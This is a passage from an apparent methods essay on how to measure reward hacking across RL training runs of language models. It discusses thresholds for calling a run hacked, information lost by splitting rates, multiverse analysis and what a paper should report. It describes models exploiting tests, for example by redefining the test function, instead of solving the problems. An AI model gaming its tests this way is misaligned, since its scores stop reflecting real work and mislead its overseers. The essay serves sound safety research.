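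The team used a separate category for correct solutions that also redefined the test function, and this distinction matters late in training. In some runs, these solutions became less common towards the end, while plain hacks became more common. The model was unlearning how to solve the problems. A score that pooled the two categories would show little of this change.

The hacked label also covered very different outcomes. In one variation, the prompt explained that the tests use assert statements and raise an error on failure. The team still observed hacking within 200 steps, but the trained model hacked in only about 21% of test attempts, compared with 79% under the original prompt. The team's rule counts this run as hacked, but a 50% cut-off on the test rate would count it as clean. The team trained only one run of this variation, so the lower rate may partly reflect the seed. Khalifa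 and colleagues likewise put two models in their "hacking" class, although one peaked at about 60% and the other at 96%.

The same run can count as hacked by its training rate and clean by its test rate. In some setups, the team trained models with a system prompt that encouraged the exploit, then removed the prompt for testing. Nearly all of these runs hacked during training, so a count based on training would put them in one class. On the test problems, though, some models rarely hacked and others did so almost all the time.

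The team averaged 30 attempts at each problem (ten from each of three runs), then compared average test rates using a t-test paired by problem. This test accounts for differences between problems but not between runs. In one setup, the average hack rate was 15% and one of the three runs had hacked. If the other two runs were near zero, the hacked one must have been near 45%. Over 113 problems, an average of 15% would almost certainly differ significantly from zero. But if each run has a one-in-three chance of hacking, three new runs would include no hacked run about 30% of the time. The significant result would therefore apply to those three trained models rather than to the training recipe. The team reports high variability between runs and warns that looking at a single run would often have led to wrong conclusions.

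### How much information a split discards

Statisticians have long objected to splitting graded measurements into two classes. Their argument is easiest to follow for a measure that is normally distributed across runs, with standard deviation σ. The log-odds of the final hack rate might be approximately normal, but the rate itself is bounded between 0 and 100% and often clusters at those limits.

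To estimate the mean from n runs, a study can average the n values, and the average has a variance of σ²/n. If the study keeps only the share p of runs above a cut-off, it can still work back to the mean, because a higher mean puts more runs above the cut-off. When the mean rises by a small amount δ, the share rises by hδ/σ, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. The share has a sampling variance of p(1−p)/n, so the mean calculated from it has a variance of σ²p(1−p)/(nh²). Dividing the first variance by the second gives the fraction of the information that the split keeps:

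h² / [p(1−p)].

When the cut-off is at the median, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the fraction is 2/π, or 64%. The fraction falls as the cut-off moves away from the median in either direction.

| Share of runs above the cut-off | Information kept | Ten runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 6.4 runs |
| 30% | 58% | 5.8 runs |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 runs |
| 2% | 12% | 1.2 runs |

Sorting runs into hacked and clean loses more information when hacking is rare. If only a tenth of runs reach the cut-off, a study needs 29 labelled runs to estimate the mean rate as precisely as it could from ten graded rates.

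Sorting runs into hacked and clean also makes it harder to detect a relation between the final hack rate and another variable, such as the learning rate. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting one variable at its mean weakens a statistical test as much as discarding 38% of the cases. Splitting both variables, as a study would if it also sorted its learning rates into high and low, weakens the test as much as discarding 60%.

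In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) simulated a sample of 50 in which two variables had a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03). Splitting one variable at its median lowered the correlation to 0.21 (p = 0.15). For samples of 50 from the same population, the split reduced the chance of detecting the correlation from 84% to 63%, as much as reducing the sample size to 32 would have.

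Splitting is not reliably conservative in small samples, although some researchers defend it on the grounds that an effect which survives it must be strong. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a population with a correlation of 0.30, and the median split increased the correlation by chance in 24% of them. Chance would have an even larger effect with only ten runs.

Clinical trials offer a large set of real examples. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes an analysis of 21,435 randomised trials, about two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the rest, but larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The researchers concluded that trial designers compensate for the poor information in such outcomes, but not enough. Some of the difference may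 arise because trials with yes-or-no outcomes study different diseases and treatments.

Hack rates are rarely normally distributed, and how much information a split loses depends on the shape of their distribution. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, report that a median split is only 48% efficient when the variable is exponentially distributed, with many small values and a long tail. But *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) lists high skew among the few justifications for a split. MacCallum and colleagues recommend transforming the variable or fitting a curve instead. Their advice seems better for hack rates, because log-odds or a model of the hack counts can handle the skew without giving 15% and 97% the same label.

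For the ten invented runs, we can calculate the loss directly as the share of the variation in final rates that disappears when each rate is replaced by its group's average.

| Runs | Cut-off | Hacked | Variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten graded rates | 2% | 8 of 10 | 19% |
| Ten graded rates | 10% | 5 of 10 | 62% |
| Ten graded rates | 50% | 3 of 10 | 88% |
| Seven below 1%, three above 90% | anywhere between | 3 of 10 | over 99% |

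The 50% cut-off does quite well by this measure, because most of the variation in percentage points comes from the three highest runs. It does badly for questions about the lower runs, because it gives 0% and 35% the same label. Altman and Royston (2006) also object in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that a split makes similar values on either side of it look very different. A 10% cut-off, for example, puts the runs at 8% and 15% in different classes. If the study estimates the final rate from one batch of 256 independent rollouts, the run at 8% also has about a one-in-eight chance of being labelled hacked.

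### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the runs

The harm is greater when researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the results. Suppose a countermeasure halves the final hack rate of each of the ten graded runs.

| Cut-off | Hacked without the countermeasure | Hacked with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 10% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Depending on the cut-off it chose, a team could accurately report that the countermeasure eliminated hacked runs or that it hardly made a difference. The average rate falls from 31.5% to 15.8% regardless of the cut-off.

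In medical research, analysts have sometimes tried every possible cut-off and kept the one with the smallest p-value. According to Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, this raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 25% to 50%. It also exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Their example is a trial in 207 patients with a liver disease. The "optimal" age for separating young from old patients was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 after they adjusted for other factors. At 65, the older group's estimated risk of death was 4.2 times that of the younger group. They also split the patients in half at random 50 times, each time choosing the cut-off on one half and applying it to the other. The median estimate of the risk ratio was then 1.8.

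Trying three cut-offs does less damage than trying fifty, especially because the results at different cut-offs overlap. But a team that looks at its curves, sees a gap at 20% and puts the cut-off there has also used the data to choose, even if it didn't mean to search. Altman and Royston advise against ever using a cut-off because it gives the most convincing result. They prefer even a round number or the value from an earlier study.

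An advantage of a fixed cut-off is that other teams can use it too. But a review cited by Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei found 19 different cut-offs for a single measure of cell division in breast cancer, which made the studies hard to compare. Research on reward hacking already uses rules based on 25%, 50% and a comparison with correct answers, as well as the 10% that EleutherAI chose arbitrarily, so "3 in 10" may mean different things in different studies.

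### When two classes are the right description

Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, criticises the habit of sorting patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who didn't, but accepts that some divisions are natural, such as cured and not cured after an infection. MacCallum and colleagues allow a split when a separate analysis has shown two groups with a clear boundary between them. They also allow it when many values are exactly zero, as with the number of cigarettes people smoke per day.

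The cigarette example is an imperfect match for hacking. A non-smoker smokes no cigarettes, but a model with no observed hacks might have shown some if the team had sampled more rollouts. Splitting runs into "no hacks" and "some hacks" could therefore put identical models in different classes.

A yes-or-no label is also appropriate when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to discard a run or release a model. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei call such divisions necessary and sensible in the clinic, where a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, but they object to using them in research. A team can analyse the graded rates and apply its decision rule afterwards, but it can't recover the rates from a list of labels.

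The best argument for two classes is that an average can describe a run that never occurs. With seven runs below 1% and three above 90%, the average is close to 30%, but a model trained with this recipe is unlikely to hack in 30% of its attempts. It is more useful to say that the recipe has a 30% chance of producing a model that hacks nearly always. That description would be wrong for the graded set, where one of the three runs above 50% ended at 62% and another run ended at 35%.

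Researchers can report the chance that a run hacks separately from the severity of hacking in the runs that do. At a 10% cut-off, five of the ten graded runs hacked, with an average final rate of 59.8%. A countermeasure that makes fewer runs hack changes the count, and one that makes hacked runs milder mostly changes the average, though runs that cross the cut-off can change both.

### Evidence for two peaks

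Whether a split is harmless depends on how outcomes are distributed over seeds. The most thorough evidence comes from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The researchers trained small models on addition, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the results had two peaks, with some models solving the longer problems and others failing. The most common result jumped abruptly at one size, while the average and the share of models above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

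The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 random resets for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models got almost no answers right because they failed to use the answer format. At 10%, one group of models still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored at about the guessing level or better. The distribution of scores therefore had one peak or two, depending on the share of questions in the mixture.

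An accuracy score could create such groups artificially, because an answer that is almost right counts as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss, a continuous measure that reflects the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and still found two groups. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The distribution of training loss had only one peak, so ordinary variation between seeds does not always produce groups.

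A third experiment is closer to the choice between honest work and an exploit. The training data for a grammar task were compatible with two rules, and new sentences revealed which one a model had learned. Three-layer models used the rules inconsistently and clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Hacking and solving the problem are also alternative ways to earn the same reward, which makes two peaks plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not study reward hacking.

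The run_tests() experiments give more direct evidence, though less of it. Most runs with a monitor either showed almost no hacking at the end or broke out to a hack rate of 40% to 60%. This pattern has two peaks, but it pools about 30 runs from different setups, with only three seeds per setup, so some of the separation could come from differences between setups rather than between seeds. The choice of cut-off is also harmless only if it lies between the peaks. A cut-off of 20% would separate the two groups, while one of 50% would split the upper group and label some of the breakouts clean.

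### Late runs and different runs

Runs can end training in two groups even if they are all of one kind. Suppose that every run of a recipe eventually hacks, that the seed affects only when the climb begins, and that half of the runs have reached 50% when training stops. Suppose also that the step at which a run reaches 50% has a standard deviation of 40 steps, as before. If each run climbs as steeply as under the GRPO law with groups of 16, it goes from 10% to 90% in about four steps. Only 4% of runs are then between 10% and 90% when training stops, while 48% are below 10% and 48% are above 90%.

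Such a study would find two sharply separated groups and a 50% probability of hacking per run at almost any cut-off. But the clean runs are just late, so the probability would approach 100% with more training. A count that is stable across many cut-offs therefore doesn't show whether it would stay the same over a longer training run.

Seeds seem to affect when abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each, and found that some abilities emerged abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned attention patterns that the task requires. A model without the ability at one checkpoint may therefore acquire it later. But Zhao and colleagues' grammar models suggest that a model that has settled on a competing rule may keep it. Final hack rates alone don't show which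 case applies to a clean run. Continuing some of the clean runs would help, although a run that stays clean could still hack later.

### What ten runs can say

Zhao and colleagues needed 80 or more seeds per setting to describe these distributions. With ten runs, it is easy to miss a third group between hacked and clean. If 10% of a recipe's runs end with intermediate hack rates, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include none of them. If the share is 20%, the chance is still 11%. When none of ten runs ends with an intermediate rate, the share of all runs that do could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

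Apparent groups can also arise by chance. The largest gap in the ten graded rates is the 28 points between 62% and 90%, which might make the top two runs look like a separate group on a chart. But if there were no groups and final rates were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, about a third of samples of ten would contain a gap at least that wide. The set with seven runs below 1% and three above 90% is much stronger evidence of grouping, because rates distributed that way would almost never leave the whole middle empty. It still doesn't show that there are exactly two groups.

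The probability that a run is hacked is just as uncertain, even if nobody disputes the cut-off. Three hacked runs in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If one recipe has no hacked runs in ten, another would need five in ten to differ significantly by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts. With three runs per setup, as in the run_tests() experiments, zero hacked runs are compatible with a per-run probability as high as 63%, and three hacked runs with a probability as low as 37%.

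## How can a study show that its result does not depend on the definition?

Changing the onset threshold can change which of two recipes reaches onset first. Suppose recipe A starts with a hack rate of 0.1%, and its log-odds of hacking rise by 0.10 per step. Recipe B starts at 1%, and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per step. The table gives the step at which each recipe's true hack rate crosses a threshold.

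| Threshold | Recipe A | Recipe B | Earlier onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 14 | B |
| 5% | 40 | 33 | B |
| 10% | 47 | 48 | A |
| 25% | 58 | 70 | A |
| 50% | 69 | 92 | A |

B starts with a higher hacking rate, and A catches up at step 46, when both recipes hack in about 9% of rollouts. So B hacks earlier if the threshold is below 9%, and A hacks earlier if it is higher. The example also fits Deng and colleagues' finding that a higher starting rate does not necessarily lead to an earlier t50.

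A study can report, without naming a threshold, that hacking emerges earlier under one training recipe than under another only if that order holds at every threshold a reader might reasonably use. The first check below takes the least work.

### Fixing the rule before the runs

A team can write down its onset rule before training starts. The rule has to specify the threshold, any smoothing, the version of the detector, which rollouts go in the denominator, the training horizon, and how to treat runs that never cross the threshold. If the team needs pilot runs to choose the rule, it should leave those runs out of the final comparison.

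Committing to a threshold in advance stops the team from choosing the one that gives the more interesting answer, but the answer still depends on the threshold. A team that committed to 2% would report that B hacks earlier, a team that committed to 50% would report the opposite, and neither would know about the other result. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, argue more generally that when valid analyses disagree, a plan that names only one of them blindly commits the researchers to one conclusion.

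### Onset at every threshold

The next check is to report the onset as a function of the threshold. For curves like those of A and B, the function is simple:

A: t_τ = 69 + 10 × ln(τ/(1−τ))
B: t_τ = 92 + 20 × ln(τ/(1−τ)).

The first number is t50, and the second is the number of steps the recipe needs to raise its log-odds by one. The two lines cross at a threshold of 9%.

A team can plot the onset at every threshold directly from a real run's data, without a formula. The onset at threshold τ is the first step at which the highest hack rate so far reaches τ, so the plot is that running maximum with the axes swapped. It should start above the detector's false-positive rate, and it ends at the highest rate the run reached. To compare recipes, the team can take the median onset across runs at each threshold, counting a run that hasn't reached the threshold as later than the horizon.

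For Beigi and colleagues, such a plot would show how far the thresholds can move before the ability no longer comes ahead of hacking.

Sampling error makes the crossing point less certain. Suppose each recipe has ten runs, and onsets vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 steps. The difference between the two average onsets then has a standard error of about 4.5 steps. If the team treats differences of less than two standard errors as undecided, it can report that B is earlier for thresholds below about 4% and A is earlier above about 20%, but that the data don't settle the order in between.

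### Every reasonable combination

The threshold is only one of the choices. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the reasonable options for every choice, run the analysis with each combination, and report all the results. One way to present them is a *specification curve*, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options that produced each one beneath it, so readers can see which choices change the result.

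Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate this with a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Testing it required five main decisions, such as which storms to exclude as outliers and how to measure the femininity of a name. The reasonable options gave 1,728 combinations. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and most had the sign the original study predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. Four critical letters had each argued for a different analysis. The curve showed that changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis removed the significant effect, so there was no need to decide which critic was right.

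For recipes A and B, a small multiverse could combine the following options:

- a threshold of 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50%
- raw hack rates or a ten-step trailing average
- a perfect detector, one with 80% sensitivity, or one with 40% sensitivity (the last two with 99% specificity)

That makes 30 combinations. Without sampling noise, A has the earlier onset in 18 and B in 10. In the other two, neither recipe has an onset, because the rate measured by the weakest detector never reaches 50%. Smoothing doesn't change which recipe comes first, since it delays both by four or five steps. At the 5% threshold, however, switching to the weakest detector reverses the order. Its measured rate doesn't reach 5% until the true rate is about 10%, and by then A has overtaken B.

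If the result is a share of hacked runs, the list of choices should include the cut-off for counting a run as hacked and whether it applies to the run's final, highest or average rate. The 12 threshold pairs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are a multiverse of this kind with two choices.

Most of these checks need no further training. Researchers can change the threshold or the smoothing using only the counts from each step, and they can change the detector by relabelling stored rollouts.

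### What the share of combinations means

In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a share such as "18 of 30" as a probability, here a 60% chance that A really hacks earlier. The share depends on which options the researchers listed, and they did not draw those options at random from a population. With the same recipes but thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10%, B would have the earlier onset in 22 of the 30 combinations and A in 8.

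The 30 combinations are also not independent evidence, because they all use the same runs. If one of A's runs happened to start hacking early, it would be early in nearly every combination. A multiverse analysis shows how much the result depends on the choices made in the analysis, but it can't make up for having few seeds.

Simonsohn and colleagues account for the shared data by shuffling the labels. If the recipe made no difference, the labels "A" and "B" would be interchangeable. The team can therefore reassign them to the runs at random, recompute all 30 comparisons, repeat this many times, and check how often the shuffled labels give a median difference as large as the real one. With ten runs per recipe, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels. With three per recipe, there are only 20, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 10%.

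The median difference would be a poor summary to test for A and B. The combinations in which B is earlier partly cancel those in which A is earlier, so a team could conclude that the recipes hardly differ even though their curves have very different shapes.

### The objection from bad combinations

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that a large multiverse can hide a real effect. Suppose that an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and that one option is clearly better in each case. Treating the options as equally good gives 32 combinations, and only one of them (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%.

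They demonstrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of estimates were significant, so a reader would probably conclude there was no effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify, which left two sets of six analyses. In one set, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, somewhat below 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. In the other, they were close to zero. The sets differed in whether they treated fatigue as a consequence of depression or as one of its causes, and the data could not settle which was right. The example is favourable because its designers knew the true effect.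 But the smaller analysis isolates the question on which the result depends, which was hard to see among 1,216 estimates.

One reply is that bad combinations should be left out of the set from the start. Simonsohn and colleagues include only analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate each other. Thresholds of 49, 50 and 51% would be duplicates. A combination can also be bad even though each part is sensible. For example, requiring three crossings in a row adds no protection when each value is already a ten-step average, as an earlier section explained. Researchers will still disagree about what is reasonable, but if two teams publish their full sets, they can see whether they disagree about which methods are valid or merely reported different results from the same set.

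Short and colleagues distinguish defensible methods from interchangeable ones. A method is defensible if a reviewer would accept it on its own. Two methods are interchangeable only if they should give the same answer to the same question. Researchers can use a wide set of defensible methods to find out why published studies disagree. To test one claim, they need interchangeable methods, and if their methods answer different questions, they should run a separate multiverse for each question.

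That advice suits hack rates well. Researchers use thresholds of 2% and 50% to answer different questions, so they learn little about either from pooled results. Among the 30 combinations, B comes first in 10 of the 12 cases with a threshold of 2% or 5%. At 25% and 50%, A comes first in all ten cases that have an onset. The two exceptions at the low thresholds come from the detector with 40% sensitivity. Detectors with different known error rates aren't interchangeable until the team corrects for those errors, and after correction B comes first in all 12 low-threshold cases.

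This leaves a team free to exclude combinations it dislikes. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the multiverse, including the reasons for each exclusion. For a reward-hacking study, the plan could name two or three purposes, such as early warning and dominance, with a few thresholds for each.

### A growth curve for each run

A study can also avoid the onset and describe the whole climb. The simplest useful description is a logistic curve with three numbers, the starting rate p₀, the growth rate r and the ceiling K:

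p(t) = K / (1 + ((K − p₀)/p₀) × e^(−rt)).

Recipe A has p₀ = 0.1%, r = 0.10 and K = 100%. Recipe B has p₀ = 1%, r = 0.05 and K = 100%. These numbers explain the reversal directly, because B starts higher and A grows faster. They also give the onset at any threshold below the ceiling:

t_τ = (1/r) × ln[τ(K − p₀) / (p₀(K − τ))].

By contrast, a count of hacked runs after 200 steps would probably show no difference between the two recipes, because every run of both would be classed as hacked by then.

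Like a broken-line fit, this description is only as accurate as the assumed shape. A logistic fit to a run that follows the GRPO law will get the starting rate or the later climb wrong, so the team should plot the fitted curve against the observed rates, especially the low ones.

It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from a short run. Suppose recipe B stops at step 60, with a hack rate of 17%. A curve with a ceiling of 50% and a growth rate of 0.054 stays within about half a percentage point of B's true curve for all 60 steps. One batch of 256 rollouts has a standard error of one to two points for most of those steps, so it would be hard to tell the two curves apart from the data. Yet B's true curve reaches 50% at step 92, while the other never does. If a run ends while the hack rate is still climbing, the team should report the range of ceilings that fit the data.

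### Areas and counts

The area under the hack-rate curve up to the horizon T is the sum of the hack rates:

area = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T.

An area of 20 means as much hacking as 20 steps in which every rollout is a hack. Dividing by T gives the average hack rate. The total number of rewarded hacks weights each step by its number of rollouts, nₜ:

total = n₁H₁ + n₂H₂ + … + n_T H_T.

This formula assumes that every hack earns the reward. If the detector also counts failed attempts, the team has to leave those out. With 256 rollouts per step, the recipes compare as follows.

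| Training stops at | Average rate, A | Average rate, B | Rewarded hacks, A | Rewarded hacks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 370 | 560 |
| Step 100 | 32% | 18% | 8,200 | 4,700 |
| Step 200 | 66% | 54% | 33,600 | 27,800 |

This table uses no threshold, but the order still reverses. B has more hacking than A if training stops before about step 60, and less if it stops later. The order now depends on the horizon instead of the threshold, which is an improvement when the horizon has a practical meaning, for example because the team always trains for 100 steps.

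In long runs, measuring the area under the hacking curve is nearly equivalent to using a 50% threshold. If hacking climbs along a logistic curve to 100% and stays there, the area is almost exactly T minus t50, where T is the length of the run. After 200 steps, the areas of A and B differ by 23 steps, the same as the gap between their t50 values.

The area's main advantage is that it averages out sampling noise. With independent rollouts, the area for one run of A over 100 steps is about 32, with a standard error of 0.2. Differences between seeds would be far larger. But the area doesn't distinguish a run that hacks in 20% of rollouts for 100 steps from one that hacks in all of them for 20 steps. False positives also accumulate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts would add about 120 false hacks to A's 370 by step 50.

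The number of rewarded hacks, which measures what training has reinforced, can differ between recipes at the same threshold. When each recipe crosses 50%, A has been rewarded for about 1,800 hacks and B for about 3,600, because B takes longer to climb to 50%.

Comparing counts is misleading when batch sizes differ. At equal hack rates, a recipe with 64 attempts per problem produces four times as many hacks per step as one with 16. The count also overstates the effect of late hacks. At step 100, about 96% of A's rollouts are hacks. If that rate is the same for every problem, about half of the groups of 16 contain only hacks. Those groups have no effect on a GRPO update, but each adds 16 hacks to the count.

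### A result that readers can recompute

Suppose a team has trained ten runs of each of two recipes, A and B, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Its main result might read: "The median t50 was step 69 for A and step 92 for B. The order reverses for thresholds below about 9%." The team would publish the following alongside this result so that readers could apply another rule.

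| Item | Entry in this invented example |
|---|---|
| Counts for every run and step | Rollouts sampled, rollouts rewarded, rollouts flagged, and flagged rollouts that earned reward, for each problem |
| Definition of a hack | Fails the real tests but passes the training tests |
| Detector | Name and version; flagged 240 of 300 hand-labelled hacks and 3 of 300 other rollouts |
| When the team measured the errors | Steps 0, 50 and 100, with separate figures for each |
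| Onset rule | First step at which the corrected hack rate reaches 50%, without smoothing |
| Training horizon | 100 steps for every run, with the learning-rate schedule |
| Runs without onset | None for A; two for B, recorded as later than step 100, with highest rates of 41% and 46% |

Each entry adds information missing from the medians. The two unfinished runs of B would both have an onset under a 40% threshold, which a reader couldn't know if the team had just entered step 100 for them. The separate error figures show whether the detector got better or worse at recognising hacks during training.

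The counts matter most, because different hack rates can be computed from them. One line of the log from a run of A records 256 rollouts at step 60, of which 102 earned the reward. The detector flagged 61, all of them rewarded, so the raw hack rate is 61/256, or 24%. Correcting for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% gives (0.238 − 0.01)/0.79, or 29%. As a share of rewarded rollouts, the rate is 61/102, or 60%. The same batch is therefore below a 25% threshold on the raw rate, above it after correction, and above even a 50% threshold if only rewarded rollouts count.

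The table of counts would have 2,000 lines, or 32,000 with one line per problem, and either version is small enough to attach to any paper. But a reader who wants to try a different detector needs the text of all 512,000 rollouts.
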